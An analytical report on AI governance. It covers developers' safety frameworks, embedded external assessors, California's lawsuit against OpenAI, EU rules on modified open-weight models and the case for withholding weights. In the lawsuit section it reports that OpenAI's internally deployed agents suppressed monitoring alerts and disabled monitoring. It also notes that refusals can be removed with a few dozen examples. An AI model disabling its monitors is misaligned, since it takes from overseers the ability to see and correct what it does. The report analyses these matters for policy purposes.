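Both state laws rely heavily on developers' own safety frameworks, so the contents of these frameworks matter more than when they were voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, and eleven covered the security of the weights. Only seven committed to elicitation, which means testing in a way that doesn't underestimate what a model can do. Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA made no such commitment. A company that tests with a poor scaffold may never find that its model passes the threshold for stronger safeguards.

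METR compared twelve companies' frameworks on nine elements, none of which was internal use. Eight frameworks had the closest element, a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, and nine had conditions for halting deployment. Magic and NVIDIA covered only development, while Naver, Amazon and xAI covered only deployment. A company that promises only to delay a launch can keep using the model internally in the meantime. None of the twelve companies is Chinese, so the comparison leaves out Moonshot and DeepSeek, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

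METR recorded whether each element was present. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each company had committed to, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54%.

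Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", often without naming who decides. These findings about wording are harder to dismiss than the scores, which depend on how the researchers weighted their criteria. A young industry was also bound to compare poorly with aviation. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a new reason to word their frameworks vaguely. A company can be fined for failing to pause if it promised to pause, but not if it promised only to consider pausing. The law offsets this a little by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though this doesn't prevent the company from weakening its commitments. Stelling and colleagues add that nobody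 yet knows what would legally count as a violation.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, the two largest US labs started giving outsiders inside access to check some of this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

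OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This could reveal more about internal use than any of the laws. A quarterly summary covers only what the company chose to assess, but someone with an employee's access may notice what the company overlooked, such as a group of workers whose traffic skips a filter. It is also a clear improvement on METR's earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

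Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have a regulator's powers behind them and the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR's staff work under an agreement with the company they assess. METR also works at both labs, so any weakness in its methods affects both assessments. How much the limits on publication matter will depend on what the companies redact. Redacting a customer's name does the public no harm, but redacting which safeguard failed could remove the main finding.

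### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the suit alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices. No court has yet tested these allegations.

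According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance under state law because its conduct endangers critical infrastructure and the public. He also argues that the company's promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

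A public-nuisance claim doesn't depend on whether the model was released. If the court accepts the claim, a developer could be liable for an internal test that involved no customers, and could pay far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty. The state may find it harder to show that one contained incident is a continuing danger to the public.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. The first argument may not help OpenAI much, because an attack is easier to foresee if every lab has the problem, although several labs discovered their own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed this one. The state's case is probably helped more by the fact that staff saw suspicious activity in June and let the tests continue.

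Boone reports that the suit also cites OpenAI's own October statement that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that what they disclose can be used against them in court. Legal duties to report weaken this incentive to stay silent, because a company that must disclose an incident anyway gains less by keeping quiet. However, the narrow definition of a critical safety incident leaves most incidents outside those duties.

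### What the law asks of people who modify a model

Under the EU AI Act, someone who modifies an open-weight general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version and take on a provider's duties, such as documentation, for the part they changed. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines limit this to significant modifications. As a rough test, a modification is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

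In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) points out that the most dangerous modifications need almost no computing power and so escape this rule. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, someone modifying it would have to train it on about 5 trillion to count as a provider. Removing its refusals with a few dozen examples might take 100,000 tokens, which is 50 million times fewer.

California's law leaves out the same people because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, the required computing power. A hobbyist with a rented graphics card does not meet this requirement.

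The rule sensibly spares a school that trains a small model on its timetable data from producing the same paperwork as an AI lab. But computing power measures how much someone changed a model, and for safeguards, whether the change strengthens or weakens them matters more. A rule for anyone who publishes a model with its refusals deliberately removed would fit the problem better, though it would also cover security researchers, and an anonymous uploader in another country could ignore it.

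Other laws can apply once someone uses a modified copy. Gomes notes that a company that deploys one may be subject to the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026. These rules give a bank a reason to check what it downloads, but they do little about someone who runs a modified copy at home and sells nothing.

### The argument over withholding weights

Because copies are so hard to control, the most important decision is whether to publish the weights at all. People who favour withholding them stress that a developer can never take them back. Their opponents reply that rivals will publish similar models anyway, and that defenders need models without a provider's restrictions.

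Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out both cases in one mathematical model. If a developer withholds its weights, each group of people may still find an adequate substitute, by stealing one, buying access or waiting for a rival's release. When group *i* finds substitutes at a rate of λ<sub>i</sub> a year, the ability that release adds for that group after *t* years is

Δ*C*<sub>i</sub> = *q*<sub>i</sub> × e<sup>−λ<sub>i</sub>*t*</sup>

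where *q*<sub>i</sub> is how useful the model is to the group. With Commey's illustrative rates, and a model equally useful to everyone, the position after one year is:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute if the developer withholds | What release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, well-funded attackers (λ = 0.95) | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders (λ = 0.70) | 50% | 50 percentage points |
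| Opportunistic attackers (λ close to 0) | Almost none | Nearly 100 percentage points |

The first two rows support release, because withholding hinders defenders more than it hinders the attackers people fear most. The third row supports withholding, because opportunistic attackers gain the most from release. People who focus on rival states tend to overlook this group. Whether release is better on balance depends on how many opportunistic attackers there are and how much harm each could do, which nobody has measured.

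Commey ran the full model, which also counts other benefits and drawbacks of release, with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with their safeguards on came out best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start before publication in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. The share for permanent control rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the range of assumptions and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed it. The exercise is useful mainly for showing that no policy is best under all reasonable assumptions.

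Waiting has a special value because release can't be undone, while a developer that withholds a model in March can still publish it in September. That doesn't settle whether to wait, though, because waiting can also cause permanent harm. If a hospital could have used the model to find a security flaw in April, and criminals exploit that flaw in June, publishing the model in September won't recover the patients' records.

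Reasonable evidence supports the premise that rivals will release anyway. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AISI that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI based part of this estimate on only a few simulated networks. Even if the estimate is right, withholding would still gain several months. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, so the delay could be worthwhile if maintainers repaired them in time.

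Not everyone can run an open-weight model, even if its test scores match another model's. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3. The argument that rivals will publish anyway is also partly self-fulfilling, because each developer that publishes for this reason becomes a rival that the next developer can cite.

The best-known case for the defenders comes from the Hugging Face break-in. The company's response team wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. It first tried commercial models through their APIs, but they refused the requests because these contained real attack commands and code. The team finished the analysis by running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. This also kept the evidence, some of it about stolen credentials, away from outside providers.

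The case shows that safeguards can block a defender during an incident. It doesn't show that defenders need models without refusals, since Commey's account doesn't mention anyone removing refusals from GLM 5.2. It also doesn't show that publishing weights for everyone is the only remedy. A provider could give verified incident responders an emergency mode, or a developer could supply a model for defenders to run privately. Even with better vetting, the emergency mode would still send the evidence to the provider, which self-hosting avoids. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted self-hosted model ready as a fallback. As Commey notes, nobody has compared the models on the same evidence, and Hugging Face didn't name the ones that refused.

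Gomes argues more broadly against restriction, saying it pushes people towards tools nobody monitors. His evidence includes the smuggling of export-controlled chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade rules, but neither concerns model weights, and a downloaded model is itself a tool nobody monitors. Gomes would put the controls in the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running. This might work for the largest models, but it would come too late for models of eight billion parameters, which already run on ordinary gaming cards.

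A compromise is to give defenders the model first and publish the weights later. The head start works only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. Commey gives the chance of this as

*P* = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which skilled attackers find substitutes, and τ the length of the head start in years. With his illustrative values of 2.5 and 0.95, a year gives a 70% chance. Twelve days, the gap Moonshot left before its deadline for publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, would give about 8%, even if only defenders had been able to use the model in that time. Commey therefore suggests tying publication to milestones, such as tested repairs for the most exposed software, and not to a date.

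Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold or publish a model's weights. Withholding them preserves subscription income, while publishing them can win users from a competitor and leave other people to bear the harm from misuse. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a frontier model's weights, and the RAISE Act will require the same from January. Neither law lets the state stop a release because the model is dangerous.
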